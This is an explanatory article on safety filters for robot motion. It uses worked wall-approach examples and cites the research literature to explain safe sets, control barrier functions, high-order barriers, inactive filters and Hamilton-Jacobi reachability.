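# Safe Sets and Control Barrier Functions for Robot Motion: How Permitted Actions Are Defined and What They Leave Open

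## Safe states, safe actions and safety filters

A safety filter is software that sits between the program steering a robot and the robot's motors. It checks every command and lets it through if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, it substitutes a different command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists road vehicles, walking machines, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft among the applications. The designs differ a good deal, but all of them rely on a set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, and use that set to determine which commands are acceptable now.

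### A robot and a wall

For example, a robot might move along a straight track that ends at a wall. Its *state* at any moment is its distance p from the wall and its velocity v, which is negative when the robot moves towards the wall. The *action*, which control engineers also call the control input, is the quantity the robot can change at once. Here it is the acceleration u, which is positive when it points away from the wall. Motors and brakes have limits, so we assume u is between −2 and +2 metres per second squared.

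The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. If the robot chooses a new acceleration every Δt seconds, the rule is

p′ = p + vΔt + ½uΔt²  and  v′ = v + uΔt.

A real robot has more variables and a more complicated rule. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that puts different filter designs into one framework, adds another input called the disturbance, which represents wind, motor wear and anything else the model doesn't capture accurately.

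The designers must also specify the *failure set*, which contains the states that the robot must never enter. In this case, it is every state with p below zero, where the robot would be inside the wall.

A state can be unsafe even if the robot has not yet hit anything. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) shows this with a robot approaching a wall. At speed v, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, where b is its strongest deceleration. If b is 2 metres per second squared and the speed is 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1 metre. A robot 0.8 metres from the wall at this speed will therefore hit it at about 0.9 metres per second, even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can. The same problem arises for a drone flying too fast towards an obstacle.

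*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* defines what roboticists call *inevitable collision states* for aircraft paths. A state belongs to this class if every path the vehicle could fly from it eventually passes through a forbidden state.

### Safe sets and controlled invariance

A usable definition of safety therefore has to cover the future as well as the present. A mission lasts a finite time, but usually longer than the robot can plan or predict, so designers require safety at every later step. They can't check infinitely many steps one by one, so they rely on a property called *controlled invariance*. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, always takes the robot from a state in the set to a state in the set. Checking a single step from every state in the set is then enough, because if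 no single step under the policy leaves the set, no sequence of steps does either.

A *safe set*, as Hsu and colleagues define it, is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. For the robot on the track, one such set consists of

- the states with v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 (standing still or moving away), and
- the states with v < 0 and p ≥ v²/(2b) (approaching, with enough room to stop).

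One policy that keeps the robot inside the safe set is to brake fully while approaching and then stand still. Other policies would also work, and the definition only requires that one exists. The robot does not have to follow such a policy as long as it remains able to.

### From safe states to safe actions

A safety filter has to judge commands, but a safe set classifies only states. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues explain the difficulty in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with the example of a car on a bend. If the steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car may still be on the road, with no rule broken, but in a state from which no later steering can keep it there.

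With the safe set, the filter can detect such commands early. For a given state, it works out where each possible action would lead and keeps the actions that lead to a state inside the safe set. These actions form the *safe action set* of that state. The safe action set changes as the robot's state changes, even though the safe set stays fixed.

Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 2 metres per second and chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second. At 1.5 metres from the wall, every acceleration from −2 to +2 metres per second squared is acceptable, including speeding up. At 1.2 metres the robot may coast or brake but may not speed up, because coasting for one more step puts it on the edge of the safe set. At 1.1 metres it must brake at roughly 1 metre per second squared or more. At 1 metre only full braking is safe, and at 0.8 metres the safe action set is empty.

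The most direct test, applied here, is whether the next state is still in the safe set. Control barrier functions use a stricter test that also limits how quickly the robot may approach the set's edge, so two filters with the same safe set can permit different actions in the same state.

### The filter loop

The *task policy*, or nominal controller, chooses actions to complete the robot's task. It may be a hand-written controller, a neural network or a person with a joystick. In each control cycle, the robot measures its state, the task policy proposes an action, the filter passes or changes it, and the motors carry out the result.

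Hsu and colleagues divide the filter's work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring checks whether the proposed action is acceptable. A filter can do this using a function computed in advance, whose value shows whether a state is in the safe set. It can also simulate applying the proposed action for one step and then braking fully, to check whether the robot stops before the wall. If the robot stops in time, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the robot can still use the braking manoeuvre that passed the check one cycle earlier.

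A safety filter can intervene abruptly or gently. Suppose that at 1.2 metres the task policy proposes −1, an acceleration towards the wall. A switching filter overrides it with the fallback, full braking at +2. A filter that picks the closest permitted action chooses 0 and lets the robot coast. Wabersich and colleagues simulated a switching filter on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright by a motor at its base, with a task controller set up to push it towards its limits for six seconds. The pendulum stayed within its limits throughout, but the torque jumped rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set.

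Ideally, the gentle kind of filter would keep the total deviation from the task policy's commands as small as possible over the whole run. Wabersich and colleagues point out that this is rarely feasible, since the filter usually receives each command only when the task policy issues it. Practical filters therefore tend to minimize the change to the current command, which may not minimize the total over the run.

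Safety filters are attractive because they are modular. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes them as independent of the control policy, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without verifying the filter again. The policy can even be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student flying an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

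### What the word "safe" covers

In this literature, "safe" means only that the robot avoids the failures its designers listed, provided that the model and the operating conditions hold. If the robot on the track is carrying a bowl of soup, full braking may spill the soup, but the manoeuvre still counts as safe because the failure set contains only contact with the wall.

The safety claim depends just as much on the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the filter's model still uses 2. At a speed of 2 metres per second, the filter may wait until the wall is 1 metre away before it applies full braking, and the robot then hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The proof is still correct in this case, but as Hobbs and colleagues warn, a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds once the real system departs significantly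 from that model.

Designers can allow for some of this in advance. A *robust* guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds. In the example, the designer could assume the wet-floor deceleration at all times, which doubles the stopping distance and shrinks the safe set. A *probabilistic* guarantee allows failure with a small stated probability. Hsu and colleagues consider that reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars, because a statistical assessment can miss rare and extreme events. Both guarantees require the filter to know the state, and much of the theory assumes perfect measurements.

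A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which it is supposed to work, a term that the self-driving car industry has done much to formalise. It may specify the weather, the terrain, the time of day or how nearby people and vehicles behave. The F-16 system's requirements, for example, bar it from starting a recovery during landing, aerial refuelling or flight at very low airspeed. Hsu and colleagues use the concept to answer the complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible. They argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. That reading seems right, though it shifts much of the burden to whoever specifies and checks those conditions.

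### Why a useful safe set is hard to find

Finding a safe set is often trivial. In a building where nothing else moves, the states in which the robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, because the robot can stay in them by not moving. But a filter based on this set is useless, because any acceleration from rest would take the robot out of the set, so the only action the filter permits is to do nothing.

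Many safe sets lie between this extreme and the full braking curve. Suppose the designers assume a gentle deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, although the robot can manage 2. The resulting set is valid, but at 2 metres per second the robot must now keep 4 metres from the wall instead of 1. That could make the task impossible in a narrow corridor. Early self-driving prototypes had a similar problem, and sometimes took the exit after failing to find a merge they could verify as safe. The largest safe set in this range is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid failure.

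A small safe set can be the starting point for a larger one. If the robot can reach a resting state without a collision, the state it started from is also safe, and adding all such states to the trivial set makes it much larger. For the robot on the track, full braking recovers the entire set given above. Vehicles that cannot stop mid-journey need a different starting point. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling patterns for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses safe periodic sets for the same reason.

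With two state variables and one wall, the answer fits on one line. A flying robot or a many-jointed arm has far more variables. Derajić stresses that when a robot discovers obstacles through its own sensors, the safe set changes with every new observation. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) still describes safety for general high-dimensional nonlinear systems as an open problem.

### Origins

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo gave a condition for a system without inputs to remain in a set: at the boundary, its motion must never point outwards. Viability theory later extended the idea to systems with control inputs, and so from invariant sets to controlled-invariant ones. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, functions whose values prove that a system starting in one region can never reach another. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added control inputs in 2007 and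 obtained the first control barrier functions. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the early conditions were stronger than safety requires, because they did not let the function decrease even deep inside the safe set. If the function were the distance to a wall, a robot in the middle of an empty room could not take a step towards that wall. The modern version lets the robot approach, but limits its speed towards the wall more tightly as it gets closer.

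## Control barrier functions: from a safe set to a limit on actions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) assigns every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A filter based on a CBF limits how fast this number may fall. The robot's actions determine how fast it falls, so the filter also limits the actions.

### The condition at the edge

The derivation starts with a system that has no inputs. Its state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x), where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. The safe set contains every state in which some smooth function h is at least zero. For a robot that must not touch a wall, h could be the distance to the wall. As the state moves, h changes at the rate

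ḣ(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x).

The gradient ∇h lists how steeply h rises with each state variable. It points inwards on the edge of the set, so Nagumo's condition simplifies to ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0. The system never leaves the set if and only if this condition holds.

The gradient of h must not be zero on the edge of the safe set. Suppose the safe set is the single point x = 0, described by h(x) = −x², and the system moves at the constant rate ẋ = 1. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so ḣ is zero and the condition holds, yet the system leaves the safe set immediately.

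Suppose a robot at distance d from a wall can choose its speed w towards the wall and change it instantly. With h = d, we get ḣ = −w. Nagumo's condition applies only at d = 0, where it requires w ≤ 0, so it still permits every speed one millimetre before the wall. This is safe in exact continuous time, because the robot can stop at the instant of contact, but a controller that acts every few milliseconds would drive into the wall. Early control barrier functions instead required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which here forbids any movement towards the wall.

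### The barrier inequality

The modern condition lies between the two:

ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an *extended class-K function*, meaning it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is linear, α(h) = αh, where the positive constant α is the *barrier gain*. Far inside the safe set, the right-hand side is very negative, so h may fall quickly. On the edge, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition.

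For the robot that chooses its speed, the inequality becomes w ≤ αd. With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, 1 metre per second from 1 metre and 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres. A gain of 2 doubles these limits. If the robot always approaches at the maximum permitted speed, its distance shrinks as d(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Under any other permitted motion, the distance stays at or above this curve.

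The inequality is also useful outside the safe set. There h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h must rise. Ames and colleagues point out that noise or modelling errors may push a real robot out of the set, and that a controller obeying the inequality then steers the robot back towards it.

To bring in actions in general, write the dynamics as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The term f(x), called the drift, is what the state does when the action is zero, and g(x) describes how each component of the action u changes the state. Models of this form are *control-affine*. The inequality becomes

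∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function h qualifies as a control barrier function if every state in a region around the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies this. The central theorem, as Ames and colleagues give it, says that a robot that starts in the safe set then stays in it, provided that

- h is continuously differentiable and its gradient is not zero on the edge of the set,
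- f and g are locally Lipschitz, so they don't change infinitely steeply from one state to the next, and
- the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality, and its choice is also Lipschitz continuous in the state, so it never jumps.

Papers don't always state these conditions carefully. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that proofs based on Nagumo's theorem also need the motion to exist for all time, which fails in some nonlinear models because the state goes to infinity in finite time. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) warns that one common form of the result covers only the states strictly inside the set, although the literature widely states it for the whole set. The single-point example above shows how the claim for the whole set can fail if the gradient isn't checked.

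Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient condition holds and some controller keeps the robot inside the set, then h satisfies the definition for some function α. Ames and colleagues therefore call the barrier condition minimally restrictive. This describes its effect on sets more accurately than its effect on actions, because the converse guarantees only that a suitable α exists, and the particular α an engineer picks may forbid harmless actions. With a gain of 1, for example, the robot 3 metres from the wall may not move towards it at 4 metres per second, even though in this model it could stop at any moment.

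### One flat cut through the action space

In a given state, f, g, h and ∇h have fixed values, so the only unknown in the inequality is u, which enters linearly. The inequality therefore permits every action on one side of a flat boundary in the space of actions. If the action is a single number, the boundary is a threshold. For two numbers it is a line, and for three it is a plane.

The boundary is perpendicular to the vector ∇h·g, usually written L_g h. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, split each action into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Only the first part affects safety, so the robot can use the second freely. When a robot on a factory floor approaches a pillar, for example, the inequality limits its speed towards the pillar but not its sideways speed.

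The motors' own limits cut off further pieces of the action space, as does each additional obstacle, and it can happen that nothing remains.

### The nearest permitted action

Suppose the task policy proposes the action k. The filter looks for the permitted action closest to it:

minimise ½‖u − k‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and standard software can solve it quickly. With one constraint and no actuator limits, it doesn't even need a solver. Let a stand for ∇h·g and b for −α(h) − ∇h·f, so that the constraint reads a·u ≥ b. The solution is

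u = k, if a·k ≥ b, and
u = k + ((b − a·k)/‖a‖²) a, otherwise.

The second line moves the proposal to the nearest point on the boundary. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the pillar, the gain is 1 per second, and the task policy proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards the pillar and 0.6 sideways. Then a = (−1, 0), a·k = −1 and b = −0.5. The proposal violates the constraint by 0.5, so the filter returns 0.5 metres per second towards the pillar and 0.6 sideways.

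Robots usually have several constraints. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the filter's action under any number of them. At each state, some constraints are *active*: the chosen action lies exactly on their boundaries. Given the list of active constraints, the filter can treat them as equations and solve for the action directly. Finding the list is difficult because ten constraints have 1,024 possible combinations. Since the list seldom changes from one moment to the next, the filter checks whether the old list is still correct and calls a solver only when it isn't.

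The formula is intended for aerospace and reinforcement learning. In aerospace, engineers would otherwise have to certify a solver for every flight scenario, and solvers sometimes fail to finish in time. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, thousands of simulated robots may need an answer at every step. The formula also helps with the theorem's continuity condition. If a solution exists everywhere and the active constraints point in linearly independent directions, the filter's output is Lipschitz continuous.

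Engineers can put the task into the same program. Ames and colleagues add a second inequality that makes the robot converge to its goal, and a slack variable that allows the robot to violate that inequality for a penalty. The safety inequality has no slack, so when the two conflict, the robot gives up progress toward the goal, which is one way it can get stuck.

### Relative degree and the robot at the wall

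Most robots can't change their speed instantly, because their motors produce forces and therefore accelerations. Let v be the robot's speed towards the wall and u its commanded acceleration in the same direction, so braking means negative u. The earlier wall example counted motion away from the wall as positive. The dynamics are ḋ = −v and v̇ = u.

With h = d, ḣ = −v, and the barrier inequality becomes v ≤ αd, which doesn't contain the action u. If the robot is too fast, no choice of u can correct that at this instant, because acceleration takes time to change the speed. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, encounter the same problem with a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead.

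The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. Here it is two: the first derivative of d is −v, and the second is −u. A *high-order control barrier function* repeats the barrier construction until the action shows up. Taking both gains equal to 1 per second, the steps are

ψ₀ = d,
ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + ψ₀ = d − v,
ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + ψ₁ = (−v − u) + (d − v) = d − 2v − u.

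The filter requires ψ₂ ≥ 0, which gives

u ≤ d − 2v.

At a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared when it is 3 metres away. At 2 metres it may coast. At 1.5 metres it must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 1 metre it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more.

The proof works backwards through the list. The condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier inequality for ψ₁, so enforcing it keeps ψ₁ non-negative. The condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 is in turn the barrier inequality for ψ₀, so the distance d also stays non-negative. The proof requires the robot to start with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ d, and the filter then keeps it in the set where both conditions hold.

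The second starting condition is easy to overlook, but without it the robot can hit the wall. Suppose the robot starts half a metre from the wall, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and brakes exactly as the limit u = d − 2v requires. Its distance after t seconds is (0.5 − 0.5t)e^(−t), so it reaches the wall after one second, still moving at about 0.18 metres per second. If it could brake at 2 metres per second squared, it could have stopped within 25 centimetres. Xiao and Belta note that a larger first gain can usually bring the starting state into the set, but not if the robot is already touching the wall and moving into it.

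The gains also have to be compatible with each other. For linear functions, Ames and colleagues show that choosing the gains amounts to choosing the *poles* of a linear system, numbers that determine whether it decays smoothly or oscillates. The poles must be real and negative. The limit u ≤ d − v resembles the one derived above, but a robot that follows it exactly has complex poles. Its distance to the wall would oscillate around zero, so it would hit the wall.

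The example so far assumes unlimited braking. At the edge of the set, where v = d, the filter requires braking of at least v. At 3 metres and 3 metres per second, this is 3 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared has no permitted action in this state, although it could stop in 2.25 metres. Xiao and Belta address this by scaling down the class-K functions. With both gains at 0.5, the filter requires braking of only half of v at the edge, so the robot's brakes suffice up to 4 metres per second. But the robot must then keep its speed v below half the distance d.

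Ames and colleagues apply the second-order version to the two-legged robot DURUS walking across stepping stones. The foot needs to be on the stone only at the end of the step, but a barrier function restricts the foot throughout the step. They therefore require the moving foot to stay inside one circle and outside a smaller one, drawn so that the foot can land only on the stone. Both requirements concern positions, while the motors produce torques, so the relative degree is two. Both barrier functions stayed non-negative in simulation.

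### Building the speed into the barrier

One can avoid differentiating twice by choosing a function h that already depends on the speed. Ames and colleagues give a general method, which is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest distance to the obstacle that the robot would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier function, and the backup manoeuvre is always a permitted action.

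For the wall and a strongest deceleration b, the recipe gives h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Derajić uses the same structure for robots in general, writing the safety value as the plain distance minus a correction for the dynamics that is never negative. The action now appears in the first derivative, and for v > 0 the barrier inequality becomes

u ≤ −b + (αb/v)(d − v²/(2b)).

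With b = 2, a gain of 1, a distance of 1.5 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. In the same state, the high-order barrier made it brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Both filters prevent the collision, but the safe set used here is larger than the high-order barrier's, so the robot can move more freely near the wall.

### States in which the action drops out

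If ∇h·g is zero, the inequality doesn't contain u, so it is true for every action or for none. With h = d this happens in every state, and Hobbs and colleagues use a similar example to show that a filter can't enforce such a constraint. An engineer would notice this at once, but the problem is harder to spot when ∇h·g is zero only in some states, because the filter works normally in the others.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, call a filter *inactive* in a state where it permits every action the motors can produce. A good filter should be inactive deep inside the safe set, but inactivity at the set's edge can be dangerous.

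Consider a robot on a track with position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration u, and let the safe set be the ellipse where h = 1 − x₁² − 2x₂² is at least zero. Since ∇h·g = −4x₂, the action has no first-order effect on h when the robot is at rest. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, the robot is at rest on the edge of the safe set and ḣ is zero for every action, so the filter permits the full range of the motors, which is −2 to 2 in the simulation by Brunke and colleagues. But if the controller holds each command for a tenth of a second, then by their formula only accelerations between 0 and about 0.5, roughly an eighth of that range, keep the robot inside the set.

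This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a controller whose output doesn't jump. Suppose the task policy always outputs −1. When the robot is at rest on the edge, the filter passes this command unchanged. As soon as the robot moves outwards, however slowly, the filter allows only commands of at least 0.5, so its output jumps. In practice, this results in *chattering*, a rapid switching of the command back and forth.

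This affects many ordinary designs. Brunke and colleagues prove that if g is constant and the safe set is bounded with a smooth edge, the edge always has at least one state where the action drops out of the condition. For example, with two state variables, the edge is a closed curve, which runs vertically at its leftmost and rightmost points. If position is on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical one, an acceleration pushes the state vertically, which at those points is along the edge.

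A vanishing ∇h·g can be harmless. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies the same kind of robot, but here it must stay outside an ellipse. One simulated run starts exactly on the edge, in a state where ∇h·g is zero. In that state the robot's uncommanded motion, or drift, raises h at a rate of 1 whatever the action, and the robot stays outside the ellipse for the full 8 seconds. An engineer therefore needs to check whether the drift carries the robot away from the edge in the states where ∇h·g is zero.

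In an earlier paper, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a model identified from flights of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The task policy asked for a constant −0.1, and the filter ran a thousand times a second. Its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, far more violent than the command it was supposed to correct, and the system left the safe set anyway. They propose three remedies:

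- a penalty that pulls the command towards a known safe policy as ∇h·g approaches zero,
- a rotated or shifted safe set, so that the robot meets the critical states only where the task policy is harmless, and
- several barrier functions whose critical states don't coincide.

The 2024 paper develops the last remedy. On a real quadrotor with a filter running 60 times a second, a single barrier led to oscillations and height-limit violations, while two overlapping barriers kept the drone within the limits. But in simulation, the formal guarantee required 10,000 updates a second and slightly smaller safe sets. At 100 updates a second, the sets would have had to shrink so much that the quadratic program no longer had a solution. The filter behaved well without the shrinking, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

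### Acting only at the edge

The barrier inequality restricts the robot throughout the safe set. The *safe set algorithm*, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014, restricts it only once it reaches the edge, and then requires h to rise at a fixed minimum rate. Papers on the algorithm use the opposite sign, with a "safety index" φ = −h that should stay at or below zero. In the discrete-time version in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the robot is inside the set, the next value of φ may not exceed zero, which is the next-state test from the original wall example. If the robot is outside, φ must fall by at least a fixed amount each step until it reaches zero.

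Wei and Liu compare the two methods with an index that corresponds to h = d² − d_min² − kv, where d_min is the required distance, v is the approach speed and k is the weight on that speed. With d_min = 0.5 metres, k = 1 and a robot approaching at 1 metre per second, the safe set algorithm does not intervene until the robot is about 1.12 metres away, and then requires braking harder than 2.2 metres per second squared. A barrier filter with a gain of 2 already requires braking at 1 metre per second squared when the robot is 1.5 metres away.

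Which method interferes less with the robot's task depends on the settings. If h leaves little margin, the safe set algorithm rarely intervenes, and the robot gets more done than with the barrier filter. With a wide margin, both methods intervene often, and the barrier filter's small corrections disrupt the task less than the safe set algorithm's large ones. Wei and Liu therefore propose combining them in the *sublevel safe set algorithm*, which waits until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set and then applies the barrier inequality.

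They tested all three methods on four simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals near a simulated person, in 40 scenarios of 30 seconds each. Each score is the highest average number of goals that a method reached without any collision.

| Robot | Safe set algorithm | Barrier filter | Sublevel safe set algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.17 | 6.07 | 7.23 |
| Unicycle | 2.37 | 2.73 | 3.13 |
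| Two-joint arm | collision | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Four-joint arm | 4.53 | 2.53 | 5.23 |

The mixture outperformed both of the methods it combines on every robot. An older method that adds a fixed push away from danger still scored higher than the mixture on the unicycle and the four-joint arm, which surprised Wei and Liu. Neither of the two combined methods was consistently better than the other. The scores also depend on how well the authors tuned each method, and the simulated person did not react to the robot.

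### Turning a known set into a barrier

This approach requires a suitable function h, and finding one is often the hardest part. Engineers have good methods for computing controlled-invariant sets for linear systems, but the result is usually a many-sided shape with no obvious smooth function to describe it. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn such a set directly into a barrier function in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*.

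Their construction requires a convex set, one without dents or holes, with the origin in its interior. For each state x, they ask by what factor one would have to scale the set so that x lies exactly on its edge. This factor is the *Minkowski functional* of the set, and the barrier is

h(x) = 1 − (scaling factor of x).

The function h is 1 at the origin, 0 on the edge of the set and negative outside it. If the set were the interval from −2 to 2 metres, a robot at 1 metre would have a scaling factor of 0.5 and h = 0.5.

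The filter then works in discrete time and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s)·h(present state),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With s = 1 the robot only has to remain in the set, so the filter acts at the edge and nowhere else. Smaller values damp the approach. For s = 0.2, the robot at 1 metre may go no further than 1.2 metres in the next step, and as s approaches zero it may hardly get closer to the edge at all. One setting thus covers the range from a pure edge check to an early and gentle intervention.

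A permitted action exists for every s because the set is controlled-invariant and the system is linear. For each point on the edge of the set, some action keeps it inside. Half that action keeps the state halfway between the origin and that point inside the half-size copy of the set. The state's scaling factor therefore doesn't grow, and h doesn't fall.

The filter can bring the robot back into the safe set if engineers have also computed a larger set that remains invariant under disturbances. On an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, the filter took at most 28.04 microseconds. Wabersich and colleagues offer a faster learned approximation for more complicated sets, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

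The requirements suit limits on currents, joint angles or speeds. They suit obstacle avoidance less well, because the free space around an obstacle has a hole in it and is therefore not convex. The safe set that the barrier defines also cannot be larger than the set it starts from. If that starting set leaves out half of the states from which the robot could still avoid failure, the filter leaves them out too, however s is tuned.

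## The largest possible safe set and how close methods come to it

The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because the robot can follow the policy of whichever set contains its current state. The union of all safe sets is the *maximal safe set*, or *viability kernel* in viability theory, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It is unique for a given robot model and failure set. No filter can guarantee safety from a state outside it, so a method can be judged by how much of the maximal safe set its own safe set leaves out.

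For the robot at the wall, the maximal safe set consists of the states with enough room to stop. If the robot is d metres from the wall, moves towards it at v metres per second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, the condition is v ≤ 2√d. Most robots have no such formula, so a computer has to find the set.

### Working backwards from failure

In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. He showed that a yes-or-no question, such as whether the pursuer succeeds, can be replaced by a question about a quantity, such as how close the two will come. The best strategies for the second question are also the best for the first. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* applies this idea to safety. It treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to make the robot fail and calculates how close the opponent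 can bring the robot to failure.

The calculation starts with a *margin function* m(x), which is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere. For the wall, the margin is the distance d. The *value* V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in state x and acts as well as possible while the disturbance δ does its worst. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ m(x), max_u min_δ V(x′) },

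where x′ is the state that follows x under the action u and the disturbance δ. In words, the value of a state is either its present margin or the best future value the robot can guarantee, whichever is smaller. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the order of the max and the min favours the disturbance, which can react to the action the robot has just chosen.

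V appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer approximates it by iteration. It first sets V equal to the margin at every state, which involves no lookahead. It then updates V at every state using the right-hand side, which looks one step ahead, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall, with no disturbance. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves. It starts 2 cells from the wall at a speed of 3 cells per step.

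- Without looking ahead, the value is 2, the present distance.
- One step ahead, the best action is to brake to a speed of 2. The robot then has 0 cells left, so the value falls to 0.
- Two steps ahead, the robot brakes to a speed of 1 and ends up one cell inside the wall. The value is now −1.
- Three steps ahead, the robot has stopped. The value remains −1, and looking further ahead changes nothing.

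The starting state is therefore outside the maximal safe set. If the same robot started 3 cells from the wall, it would stop just at the wall and the state's value would be 0, so that state is on the edge of the set. If a disturbance could cancel the brakes at every step, no state in which the robot approaches the wall would be safe.

Once the values converge, the states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. The robot can stay in this set by always choosing the action with the best worst-case next value. For the original wall example in continuous time, V = d − v²/4 while the robot is approaching the wall, which is the emergency-stop barrier from the previous section.

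V is hard to compute for systems with many state variables. A computer usually stores V on a grid of points, and each additional variable multiplies the size of the grid. For the inverted pendulum, which has two variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, and the calculation took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. With 100 points per variable, six variables would require a trillion points, and a drone with twelve variables would require a trillion trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Researchers have raised this limit by splitting systems into smaller parts, starting from a good first guess or building special hardware, but none of these methods removes the exponential growth.

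A grid also introduces small errors, which matter most at the edge of the set, where V is close to zero. Designers can leave a buffer there by keeping only the states with V ≥ ε. If V is exact, these states form a controlled-invariant set for every ε ≥ 0. Wabersich and colleagues used ε = 0.02 for the pendulum.

### The perfect safety filter

An action is safe in a given state if it keeps the next state inside the maximal safe set under every allowed disturbance. According to a proposition by Hsu and colleagues, there is a filter that passes every safe action unchanged, replaces every other action with a safe one, and keeps the robot safe. They call this filter perfect, or *least restrictive*.

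The proposition also implies that the perfect filter does not reduce task performance. A policy that is safe for all time never leaves the maximal safe set, since outside it the robot can no longer guarantee safety. The filter therefore never changes the actions of such a policy, including the best safe policy for any task. Engineers can build the filter without knowing the task and then optimise the task policy without considering safety. A later section covers the consequences for learning.

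A filter with a smaller safe set has no such guarantee, because the best safe policy may pass through states that the filter forbids. Suppose the robot starts at rest 2 metres from the wall and has to get within 10 centimetres of it. Inside the maximal safe set, it can accelerate for the first metre and then brake, which takes about 1.7 seconds. If a filter keeps it in the smaller set v ≤ d, the trip is also safe but takes at least 3.4 seconds, about twice as long.

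The size of the safe set matters partly because designers often don't know what the robot will have to do. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, contrasts robots in dynamic surroundings with factory arms, whose movements an expert can plan and check in advance. When a factory arm's task changes, someone has to design and check its movements again. A safety filter avoids this work, but only if it permits the actions needed for tasks its designers didn't anticipate.

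The perfect filter, however, intervenes only at the edge of the maximal safe set, where it can chatter like the switching filter in the first section. It also leaves no room for error, because once the robot crosses the edge, it may be unable to avoid failure.

### How much room the different sets leave

In the wall example, the sets can be compared directly by how much they cover of a square with distance d and speed v as its axes. The square contains all states with a distance between 0 and 2 metres and a speed towards the wall between 0 and 2 metres per second. The percentages below come from a simple calculation for this example, not from the literature.

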